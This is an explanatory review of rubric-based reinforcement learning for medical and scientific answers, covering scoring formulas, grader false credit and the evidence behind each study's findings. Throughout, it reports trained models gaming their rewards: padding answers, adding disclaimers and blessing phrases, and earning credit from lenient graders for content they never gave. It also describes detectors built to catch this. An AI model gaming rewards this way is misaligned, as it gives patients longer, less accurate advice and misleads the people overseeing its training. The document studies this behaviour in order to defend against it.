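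Strict all-or-nothing scoring may not be necessary. The single overall rating did as well as ProRubric here and slightly better on the 8B model (47.6 compared with 45.8). Similarly, Gunjal and colleagues had found that an overall rating worked better than a weighted sum. None of the successful versions gives separate credit for each criterion.

In the edit test, naming an item no longer raised the reward once the original criteria were grouped (−0.3 points). Under ProRubric, adding a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. Dropping the key advice lowered it by only 0.8 points with grouping alone and 2.2 with ProRubric, perhaps because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group and had no credit left to lose. Grouping seems to have helped more by reducing the reward for padding than by increasing the penalty for a missed decision.

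ProRubric's best result came with a mild penalty for moving away from the untrained model, when it scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. Additive scoring with the same penalty reached 27.9 and 27.7. But the benefit depends on the task. On ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many findings, ProRubric scored slightly lower than additive scoring, at 61.1 compared with 62.9.

### Making essential criteria compulsory

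ProRubric still lets one group make up for another. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this for criteria marked as essential. It computes the usual weighted sum, then sets the reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. If same-day assessment is essential, Answer B scores 0 no matter how much supporting advice it gives.

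The disadvantage is that a weak model may fail every time. If all eight answers to a question score 0, the model learns nothing from that question. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar problem when all the criteria in a rubric are merged into one all-or-nothing group. In about two thirds of the sets of answers, every answer received the same reward, and coverage was lower than with several groups.

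*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) replaces the flat list of criteria with a graph showing which criteria depend on which. In the warfarin example, credit for an INR check could depend on the answer having recognized the bleeding risk. This avoids treating every criterion in a group as equally essential, but somebody has to specify the dependencies correctly for each question.

Some changes to the formula make little difference. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared several ways of weighting them, including a tree that averages each branch separately. One grader chose the better of two answers 73.2% of the time with a flat weighted list and between 72.2% and 72.6% with the alternatives. The other scored 73.0% with the flat list and between 71.3% and 73.3% with the alternatives. These results don't contradict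 the training experiment, because all the formulas were weighted averages, which let meeting one criterion make up for missing another. The test also used finished answers that no model had optimized for the score.

### A threshold for the whole answer

The Chinese benchmark ClinConsensus makes an answer meet a minimum number of criteria before any of them count. Zheng and colleagues set the minimum at 10 of the 30 criteria, which is about the average for physicians' own answers. Each criterion from the tenth onwards then adds an equal amount:

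**score = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or 0 if the answer meets fewer than 10**

An answer that meets 9 criteria scores 0, one that meets 10 scores 4.8%, and one that meets 15 scores 28.6%. The rule removes credit for thin answers that happen to meet a few criteria, but it doesn't make any particular criterion compulsory, because any ten earn credit. An answer with 15 minor points and no emergency referral scores 28.6%, while one that gives the referral and eight other points scores 0. Zheng and colleagues describe the rule as conjunctive in spirit, but it still lets minor points make up for a missed decision.

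The 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored 17.8% to 32.9% under the threshold rule, about 20 points below the share of criteria they met. Most of this gap comes from the way the rule calculates scores, though Zheng and colleagues take it as a sign that many answers earn isolated points. If every answer from the best model, GPT-5.2, had met exactly 52.1% of the criteria (its average), all of them would have passed the threshold, but the model would still have scored only 31.6%, close to its actual score of 32.9%. The threshold rule also ranked the models in the same order as the plain average.

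In their breakdown by type of criterion, models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of the case. In roughly half of the cases, an answer could pass the threshold on generic criteria alone. Only about 1% of the passing answers did so, but none of these models is known to have trained on this score, and a model that did might learn to pass this way.

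### One point or several per criterion

These findings make it hard to decide how much a single criterion should cover. If each criterion tests only one thing, as PRBench's rules require, a model can earn points for some parts of an answer while missing others. Combining several criteria into one prevents this, but can lead the grader to give full credit when only part of the combined criterion is met. Such cases made up 36.0% of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed.

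The edit test suggests the same trade-off. Meeting a criterion only in part raised the reward by 2.2 points under additive scoring, 1.1 when the original criteria were grouped, and 3.3 under ProRubric, which rewrites each group as a paragraph. These small differences suggest that partly meeting a criterion earns more under loosely worded paragraphs than under a list of exact requirements.

The solution may be to keep the criteria small and combine the verdicts afterwards. The grader would check for same-day assessment and aspirin separately, and a program would give the 18 points only if the answer met both criteria. ProRubric's formula describes this calculation, but its experiments did not test it. The grader gave a single verdict on each group of criteria, even when it saw the original criteria.

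Qian and colleagues provide some indirect support for checking criteria one at a time. They edited answers to violate known criteria and asked graders to identify exactly which ones. When the violations were spread across several parts of the rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 23.9% of the time by checking every criterion separately, but only 16.4% of the time when it first picked out the parts that seemed to contain a violation and checked only those. It did best, at 28.2%, when it checked every criterion and was shown which part of the rubric each one belonged to. A grader that judges a whole group of criteria at once can presumably overlook a failed one in the same way.

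If a grader judges each criterion separately, one wrong rejection fails the whole all-or-nothing group, and this is more likely in larger groups. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 5% of met criteria, with each error independent of the others. In a group of eight, the average in the car accident example, it would deny credit to about a third of the answers that met all eight (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). All-or-nothing groups should therefore be small and cover only the decision itself, with ordinary additive points for the supporting advice.

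### Aggregation or missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had already found that rubric-based graders preferred a trained model while rubric-free judges preferred the untrained one. They suggest that a lack of negative criteria causes this disagreement, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the disagreement to additive scoring, and its experiments allow a rough comparison of the two explanations.

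In one experiment, the researchers kept the additive formula and added a single criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as when they grouped the original criteria. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised its score from 36.8 to 43.1. Each change helped even when the other was already in place, so neither the additive formula nor the missing criterion fully explains the drop in appropriateness. With both changes, the model still scored 11 points lower than it did before training.

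The evidence for aggregation is somewhat cleaner because grouping changed no wording, although it did change the grader's task from judging single criteria to judging groups. The added criterion requires almost the same thing as the physicians' test criteria, so some improvement was to be expected. It also carried between a fifth and a half of the original rubric's total weight. With GPT-5.6-luna as grader, however, grouping gained 7.9 points over additive scoring and the added criterion only 3.6.

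In medicine, additive scoring probably caused a substantial part of the damage, perhaps a third. In science, missing or badly worded criteria seem to matter more. Appropriateness in science, measured with four general criteria, fell 11.2 points under additive scoring. Grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria and adds failure clauses, recovered 7.5.

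Missing criteria may also explain some of the medical failures. A referral buried 2,000 characters into an answer can satisfy a criterion that only requires a referral, and no scoring formula can penalize the delay unless a criterion covers it. Nor can a formula penalize dangerous advice that the rubric's author didn't foresee, such as the ibuprofen in the baby example.

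## When the grader credits text that does not meet the criterion

A grader gives false credit when it marks a criterion as met but a stronger reference, such as a physician or a more capable model, would mark it as not met. For example, it might accept "see a doctor if the fever lasts more than two days" when the criterion requires advice to have a feverish baby examined the same day.

False credit distorts a benchmark comparison only if some models receive more of it than others. During training, any answer that benefits from a grader's mistake, even by chance, gets a higher reward.

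### Training with a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 scientific ones. The rubrics came from RubricHub. In each field, they changed only the grader between two runs, using GPT-4o-mini in one and GPT-OSS-120B in the other.

The team chose these two graders after comparing each candidate's verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the majority verdict of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

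| Grader | Field | Agreed with panel | False credit | Credit wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is the weaker grader, but it is much cheaper to run, and training needs a great many verdicts.

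Every 25 training steps, the panel regraded the model's answers to 300 test questions. It used the same criteria, weights and formula as the training grader, so any gap between the two scores had to come from different verdicts on whether answers met the criteria. For its score, the panel counted a criterion as met only if all three of its models marked it met.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the training score rose sharply in both fields. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then stopped improving and was 0.36 at step 450. Its score for the science answers rose only from 0.30 to 0.36 before levelling off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, the panel's score and the training score stayed close together.

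### The exploitation rate

To find out how much of the improvement was false, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader marked as met at one check but not at the check before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

**exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria**

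Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 4 and 3. All three panel models reject the one worth 4, two reject the one worth 3, and none rejects the one worth 5. Only a unanimous rejection counts, so the rate is 4/12, or 33%.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

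According to the panel, about two thirds of the new credit by the end of the medical run with the weak grader was for criteria that the answers did not meet. The high starting rate in science fits the earlier test, in which GPT-4o-mini gave far more false credit in science than in medicine.

The rate covers only new credit. It can rise because the model produces more text that misleads the grader, or because the model stops making real progress, so that mistakes make up a larger share of the verdicts that still change. Both probably happened here. The panel's scores levelled off, which means real progress had slowed, but the training scores kept rising, so false credit was also accumulating.

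The problem also occurred with larger models. When the team repeated the medical run with the 14B and 32B versions of the model, the panel gave the larger models' answers higher scores, but the exploitation rate still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had with the 7B model.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with a different model and reference. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade Qwen's answers to HealthBench Hard every 20 steps. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In a separate run on science questions, the score Sonnet gave on ResearchQA fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

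By the end of these runs, almost all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes gave credit for criteria the answer did not meet. Judged against Sonnet's grades, it wrongly withheld credit for at most 3.1% of criteria. In the test by Mahmoud and colleagues, before training, it wrongly withheld credit for 6.8% of the medical criteria. The models and reference grades differ, so the comparison is rough, but a drop is what one would expect if training favours answers that benefit from the grader's mistakes.

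The late answers in the *Rubric Dropout* runs were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science all of them reached the length limit. This makes it less likely that Sonnet had merely become stricter as the model's style changed.

### Three kinds of false credit

From the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit that the whole panel rejected, and sorted them into three kinds. In the examples below, the criteria about pregnancy and dermatitis come from the paper's samples, while the catalyst criterion and all the answers are invented.

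**Part of a compound criterion is met (36.0%).** One criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. An answer that says only that pregnancy dilutes the blood leaves out the cause, but the grader credits the whole criterion. In most of these cases, the answer had one required point and lacked another. In the rest, it gave too few items, such as two symptoms where the criterion requires three.

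The grading instructions already prohibited this, since they told the grader to mark a criterion as met only if the answer met every part of it, except for lists of examples introduced by words like "such as". Splitting compound criteria is therefore likely to work better than telling the grader to be careful.

**The grader reads something unstated as stated (34.6%).** One HealthBench criterion requires the answer to explain that venous dermatitis, a skin condition caused by poor circulation in the legs, shares features with other skin conditions. If an answer says only that a doctor should confirm the diagnosis, a knowledgeable grader can infer the reason and give credit for it, but a patient would learn nothing about the overlap. In about half of these cases, the answer made the main point but left out a required reason or qualification. For example, an answer might tell the patient to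 see a doctor without giving a reason, such as the risk of ulcers.

**The grader accepts a related topic in place of the precise claim (29.4%).** Suppose a chemistry criterion requires the answer to state that a catalyst increases the share of the desired product. An answer that says the catalyst speeds up the reaction describes a different property, and a catalyst may do that while still giving a poor mix of products. More often, the grader checked only the general subject. For the pregnancy criterion, it might accept the statement that blood volume increases, which doesn't compare plasma with red cells.

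GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both graders. These proportions also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of grading by rubric rather than of one model.

That conclusion depends on how they sorted the cases. GPT-5.4, which was also on the panel, wrote one sentence about each failure and was told to leave out all medical and scientific content. A smaller model then assigned each sentence to a category. Some of the similarity could come from GPT-5.4 describing different failures in the same general terms.

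### HealthBench scores and a warning signal

The panel used the same RubricHub criteria as the training grader, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 graded the answers against criteria written by physicians.

| Training grader | Before training | Best score | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 |
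| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 |

After step 200, the model trained with the weak grader lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper gives the loss as 25%, but its scores work out to 19%.) This supports the panel's finding that training had stopped helping, but the final model still scored well above the untrained one.

Regrading with three frontier models is expensive, so the team also looked for a warning signal that needs no grader. At each check, the model writes ten answers to each question with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate the probability that the model assigns to each of these answers when it can see the rubric and when it can't. They call the difference the self-internalization gap:

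**gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric**

A token is a word or part of a word. If the two averages are −1.2 and −0.8, the gap is −0.4. A gap close to zero means that the model would write much the same answers whether or not it was told what the rubric requires.

With GPT-OSS-120B as grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training. With GPT-4o-mini, it levelled off or widened again partway through. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. GPT-4o-mini's own score did not show when the panel's score peaked, because GPT-4o-mini's score was still at or near its highest point when training ended.

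In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping when the gap was smallest would have given a panel score within 0.13% of the best at all three model sizes. Stopping at the training grader's highest score would have given a panel score 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. The gap is therefore a useful signal for when to stop, but using it improves the panel score only slightly. Its main benefit would be avoiding wasted training.

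The signal also depends on a good rubric. When the untrained medical model could see the rubric, the panel gave it 0.75, about twice its best score after training with GPT-4o-mini. Answers written with the rubric in view are therefore a demanding target. But if the rubric asks for unnecessary content, a closing gap means that the model is learning to add that content.

### Credit that survives deletion

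A more direct test is to remove the content that a criterion requires and see whether the grader still gives credit. Fan and Yoon (2026) did this in *MetaRubric* after noticing that some answers earned credit for information or actions that were missing entirely, which they call vacuous credit. Vacuous credit is narrower than false credit, which also covers credit given to an answer that meets only half of a compound criterion.

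In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, a tube that holds an artery open, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion in the rubric requires asking where the patient lives. The answer mentions that guidelines differ between regions but includes neither that question nor a schedule, yet the grader marks the criterion as met.

For the deletion test, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit in training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each, one without the content that a criterion required and one without general statements that did not help meet it. The table shows how often the edited answers kept credit for the criterion.

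| Grader | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the required content should have removed nearly all the credit, but most of it remained. The newer grader did better but still gave more than two thirds of the credit. These figures don't measure how often ordinary answers receive vacuous credit. Some of the original answers may already have lacked the required content, and GPT-5.5 may have missed some of it when editing others.

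When the grader credits text that does not meet a criterion, training no longer rewards good answers over bad ones on that criterion. For example, if an answer that only mentions regions gets the same credit as one that asks for the patient's location, the reward no longer favours asking. Correcting one such verdict can be enough to make training discourage an answer it would otherwise have encouraged.

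### Making false credit harder to earn

Fan and Yoon replace the single verdict with three scores from 0 to 1. Satisfaction is how well the answer fulfils the criterion, coverage is whether the required content is present, and support is whether the evidence backs it up. The answer receives only the lowest of the three:

**credit = lowest of (satisfaction, coverage, support)**

If a grader gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage, the credit is 0. An answer that states a wrong dose can score well on coverage and still lose its credit on satisfaction. But the same model gives all three scores, so if it wrongly detects a question that the answer never asks, it may repeat that error when scoring coverage.

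Their method, MetaRubric, therefore adds a check that doesn't rely on the grader's reading of the criterion. A small model answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the answer being graded. If that answer leaves out the relevant fact, the small model can only guess. The method also lowers the reward for unsupported claims and padding, trains on pairs of questions that differ in one fact, and adjusts the wording and weights of the criteria during training.

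Fan and Yoon compared MetaRubric with GRPO, a standard training procedure, and with several variants of it. The table shows the variant that scored highest on HealthBench Hard. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, so its scores don't depend on a rubric. The HealthBench column covers only criteria about accuracy.

| Training | PubMedQA, Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA, Qwen3-8B | HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-8B |
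|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| GRPO | 72.4 | 70.0 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 76.6 | 76.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 76.8 | 13.0 | 10.3 |

MetaRubric clearly beats plain GRPO, but its lead over Dr. GRPO is small, and on HealthBench Hard the 4B model scored slightly lower with MetaRubric than with Dr. GRPO. Removing the coverage and support checks lowered that model's HealthBench Hard score by 1.2 points, while freezing the criteria's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. The checks therefore seem to help, but less than revising the rubric does. Each result comes from a single training run, and benchmark scores don't directly measure how much false credit remained.

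As a simpler remedy, Yang and colleagues randomly dropped some of each rubric's criteria at every training step and graded all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time. With about half of the criteria dropped, Sonnet's average score late in training was 2.0 points higher on HealthBench Hard and 7.0 points higher on ResearchQA.

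Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The ResearchQA score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Sonnet rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% on ResearchQA, but only from 40.4% to 37.2% on HealthBench Hard. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, because when only one was dropped, a near-duplicate could keep rewarding the same trick.

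### Planting a known bias

It is hard to test methods for detecting when a model begins to exploit its grader, because in ordinary training nobody knows exactly when that happens. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a test environment with a known fault. One grader scores the answer as usual, and another adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a planted feature, which was a particular choice of words, a blessing phrase, a fixed format or praise of the answer itself.

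The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, it began at about step 68 with blessing phrases and step 460 with self-praise, but did not appear with the format bias. The model tended to begin exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. A bias toward friendly closing lines is therefore easier to exploit than a bias toward sentences that praise the answer.

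Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the biases that led to hacking, the final score was 44.4 for particular words, 43.2 for blessing phrases and 36.1 for self-praise, the only one of the three below the starting score.

The researchers then built a detector from a language model with analysis tools. It compared answers from early and late in training, and could see the rubrics and the total reward but not the separate bonus. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each step on its own missed the hacking in three runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test didn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms. A fixed bonus for one feature is also easier to recognize than the mixture of misreadings that Mahmoud and colleagues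 found.

### How far a stronger grader helps

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader removed most of the false credit and stopped the exploitation rate from rising. This is the best-supported remedy in these studies for anyone training on rubric scores. But the panel still judged between 15% and 28% of the new credit to be false. An even stronger grader might not reduce it much, since in the test before training GPT-5 gave false credit on 4.4% of medical criteria and 4.1% of scientific ones, only slightly less than GPT-OSS-120B.

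A newer grader can also be too weak. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, the training reward rose while the scores given by three stronger models fell, as they had when GPT-4o-mini was the grader.

These results also depend on using models as the reference. The panel members in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of verdicts, but they matched human experts' verdicts no better than GPT-OSS-120B did. The panel's verdicts are therefore good evidence that GPT-4o-mini is too lenient, but much weaker evidence about the remaining disagreements with GPT-OSS-120B, where either side could be wrong. The team calls its exploitation rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, but three models can also be unanimous because they share a mistake. Each setting had only one training run, so the size of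 the effect could vary between runs.

A stronger grader also can't fix flawed criteria. Even after the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

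## Criteria that reward adding content

Medical schools have scored clinical skills with checklists for decades, and critics argued early on that a thorough performance does not always show expertise. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move between stations where they might, for example, interview an actor who plays a patient. The examiner ticks off actions on a checklist, gives a global rating of the whole performance, or does both. Grading an AI answer against yes-or-no criteria resembles using the checklist, and grading it without a rubric resembles giving a global rating.

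### Checklists for human clinicians

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) stated their conclusion in their paper's title, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. One likely reason is that a student can earn nearly every point by working through a standard list of questions, while an experienced doctor may recognize the problem early and skip the questions that no longer matter. To find out how experts' interviews differ, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, videotaped 14 clinical clerks, 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians during 15-minute interviews with simulated patients. They note that OSCE scoring had not traditionally accounted for levels of expertise.

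Checklist scores can also correlate weakly with an examiner's overall rating. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared the two for 144 people on an emergency care course and found a correlation of 0.19. The overall ratings correlated modestly with scores on a knowledge test (0.27), but the checklist scores did not correlate significantly with them.

Later results are more favorable to checklists. When examiners used both checklists and ratings to score internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years, only one of 27 stations had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. A review of 45 studies also concluded that the evidence for checklists was not as weak as people had thought.

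Checklist design probably explains some of the disagreement. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart ultrasound, both a checklist and a global scale separated levels of expertise. The researchers suggest that their checklist did well because it used a five-point scale instead of yes-or-no items. In *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, Homer, Fuller and colleagues describe a wider move towards checklists built around a case's key features, which can carry different weights. Global ratings, for their part, are open to subjectivity and bias, according to *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*.

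A checklist can measure expertise, but whether it does depends on what its items cover and how people respond to them. Students adapt their behaviour to how they think examiners will score them. Rubric-based training similarly adjusts a model to the rubric's criteria over thousands of answers.

### Why rubrics list more things to include than to avoid

An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim or a needless test.

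Criteria that reward the presence of content are much easier to write than criteria that penalize mistakes. In the feverish baby example, a physician can quickly list what a good answer contains: same-day assessment, two questions, fluids and warning signs. But the possible mistakes are too many to list. An answer could blame teething, tell the parent to wait until morning, invent a safe temperature or put the referral after ten paragraphs of background. The physician can write a specific criterion for a mistake only by thinking of it in advance.

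A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers every false claim, but it is hard to grade because the grader has to check each claim in the answer against its own medical knowledge. This breaks the rule that a criterion should contain all the facts needed to grade it. With a specific criterion, such as "gives 38°C as the high-risk temperature", the grader only has to find one sentence.

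Adding negative weights to a rubric does not necessarily stop it from rewarding added content. The haemophilia rubric from HealthBench deducts 10 points if an answer fails to direct the user to emergency help, and an answer can avoid this penalty by adding a sentence.

To measure the imbalance, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 of their medical questions, then repeated the analysis on HealthBench. The last two columns of the table show the share of the weight in their own rubrics that answers earned before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two graders.

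| What the criterion checks | Weight in training rubrics | Weight in HealthBench | Earned before training | Earned after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific claim | 49.4% | 31.6% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 8.6% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
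| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Correctness of the content | 3.6% | 7.8% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something to leave out | 5.0% | 14.7% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The figures in individual rows are approximate because some of the model's sorting looks doubtful. For instance, it put a HealthBench criterion under lists of items although the criterion requires a single explanation, of the overlap between venous dermatitis and other skin conditions. But the gap between 90.2% and 8.6% is too large for such mistakes to explain.

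### Facts, disclaimers and formatting

Multiplying each category's gain by its weight gives a rough idea of where the trained model's extra points came from. About three quarters of the total gain came from facts (the first three rows of the table), about a fifth from disclaimers, and about a twentieth from style.

An answer can earn points for correct facts even if it is wrong elsewhere. One sample criterion requires at least three symptoms of a disease. An answer that lists three real symptoms and two false ones meets it, and so does one that lists the symptoms correctly but recommends the wrong treatment. A longer list is more likely to contain the three symptoms the grader is looking for.

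**Disclaimers** had the largest increase of any category, from 25.6% to 60.4%. They are easy to learn because advice to consult a healthcare provider fits almost any medical question, even one that calls for more urgent advice. But advice to see a doctor is sometimes the most important part of the answer, which may be one reason HealthBench gives this category more than twice the weight that the training rubrics do.

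**Formatting** contributed little in this experiment, perhaps because the untrained model already earned more than half of the style points. It can still affect grading in other ways. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe TietAI's medical system, which places a numbered marker after each cited sentence. The markers are mainly for the user interface, but Cruz and Rey-Blanco say the markers also make the evidence look easier to trace when a grader checks research-related criteria. They did not measure this effect separately, and the source behind a marker may not support the sentence.

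### When judges without the rubric prefer the untrained model

To test whether the higher rubric scores meant better answers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained medical model with its untrained version on 500 questions. The judges were the same three frontier models that had checked the training grader's verdicts. When given the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

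Judging with the rubric and judging without it both produced a majority winner on 432 questions. On 304 of them (70.4%), the judges chose the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. The same judge models were used both times, so the reversal can't be due to a weak grader.

The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. They saw every pair in both orders so an answer's position would not decide the result. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

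| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness improved on the original questions. The effect was much weaker on HealthBench, where the judges reversed their preference on 33.0% of the questions with a clear winner under both methods. HealthBench gives more weight to absence-based criteria, but this comparison doesn't show whether that is the reason, because the conversations also differ and the answers grew less.

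Training with a stronger grader made the drop in quality smaller but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality scores from GPT-5.4, one of the three judges, fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and by 0.95 with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science with the stronger grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

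The instructions for the rubric-free judges probably made the reversal larger. The judges had to rate conciseness separately and were told to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a short and fully accurate one. The factual correctness rating also depends on the number of wrong claims, not the proportion. An answer with one or two wrong claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims therefore gets a 5 and an answer with 30 gets a 3.

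That is a reasonable way to judge medical advice, since a patient may act on any of the three errors. But it means the drop in factual correctness doesn't show that the trained model had less medical knowledge.

### What the correlations can show

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the total number of claims. Mahmoud and colleagues examined how these changes relate to the two types of criteria. They compared answers from eight points in training, but only with other answers to the same question. Comparing answers across questions would have distorted the results, because answers to hard questions tend to have both low rubric scores and more errors.

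| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Total claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Incorrect claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.01 | −0.12 |

As answers met more of the criteria that check whether specific content is present, they became longer and contained more claims. The number of wrong claims also rose, but the share of claims that were wrong stayed about the same. The simplest explanation is that training rewarded the model for adding content, some of which was false.

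This evidence is correlational. Comparing each question with itself removes differences between questions, but not the general effect of training. Any two things that rise steadily during a training run will correlate, even if neither causes the other. A proper test would train models on the same questions while varying the proportions of presence-based and absence-based weight. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest such experiments, including adding negative criteria aimed at particular faults. The closest existing evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where adding one criterion about staying within the question's scope recovered part of the lost quality.

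### Adjusting the score for length

Instead of listing every kind of unnecessary content, a benchmark can subtract points for length. OpenAI introduced such an adjustment with HealthBench Professional. *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives the formula, which in points out of 100 is:

**adjusted score = unadjusted score − 0.00294 × (length in characters − 2,000)**

OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of OpenAI's paper, describes the same adjustment as a loss of 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. A 3,500-character answer is 1,500 characters over, so it loses 3 × 1.47 = 4.41 points, and a rubric score of 60 becomes 55.59. The evaluator adjusts each answer separately, then averages the results. *InclusionMed* notes that only the final average has to stay within the reporting range.

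The length penalty roughly cancels the points that extra length normally adds. OpenMFM reports that raising the verbosity setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 unadjusted points, and the adjustment subtracts 3.8 points for that many characters. By contrast, giving GPT-5.4 more reasoning effort raised its score by 5.6 to 7.3 points, which OpenMFM attributes to better answers because the gain remained after the length adjustment.

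Descriptions of the adjustment usually mention only the penalty for long answers, but the formula also adds points to answers under 2,000 characters. An answer of 1,200 characters gains 2.35 points. The KMed Team applied the same formula to HealthBench Hard with a steeper rate, 3.92 points per 500 characters, and its results include an example of such a gain:

| Model | HealthBench Hard | Adjusted | HealthBench Professional | Adjusted |
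|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 50.20 | 43.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 62.36 | 59.08 |
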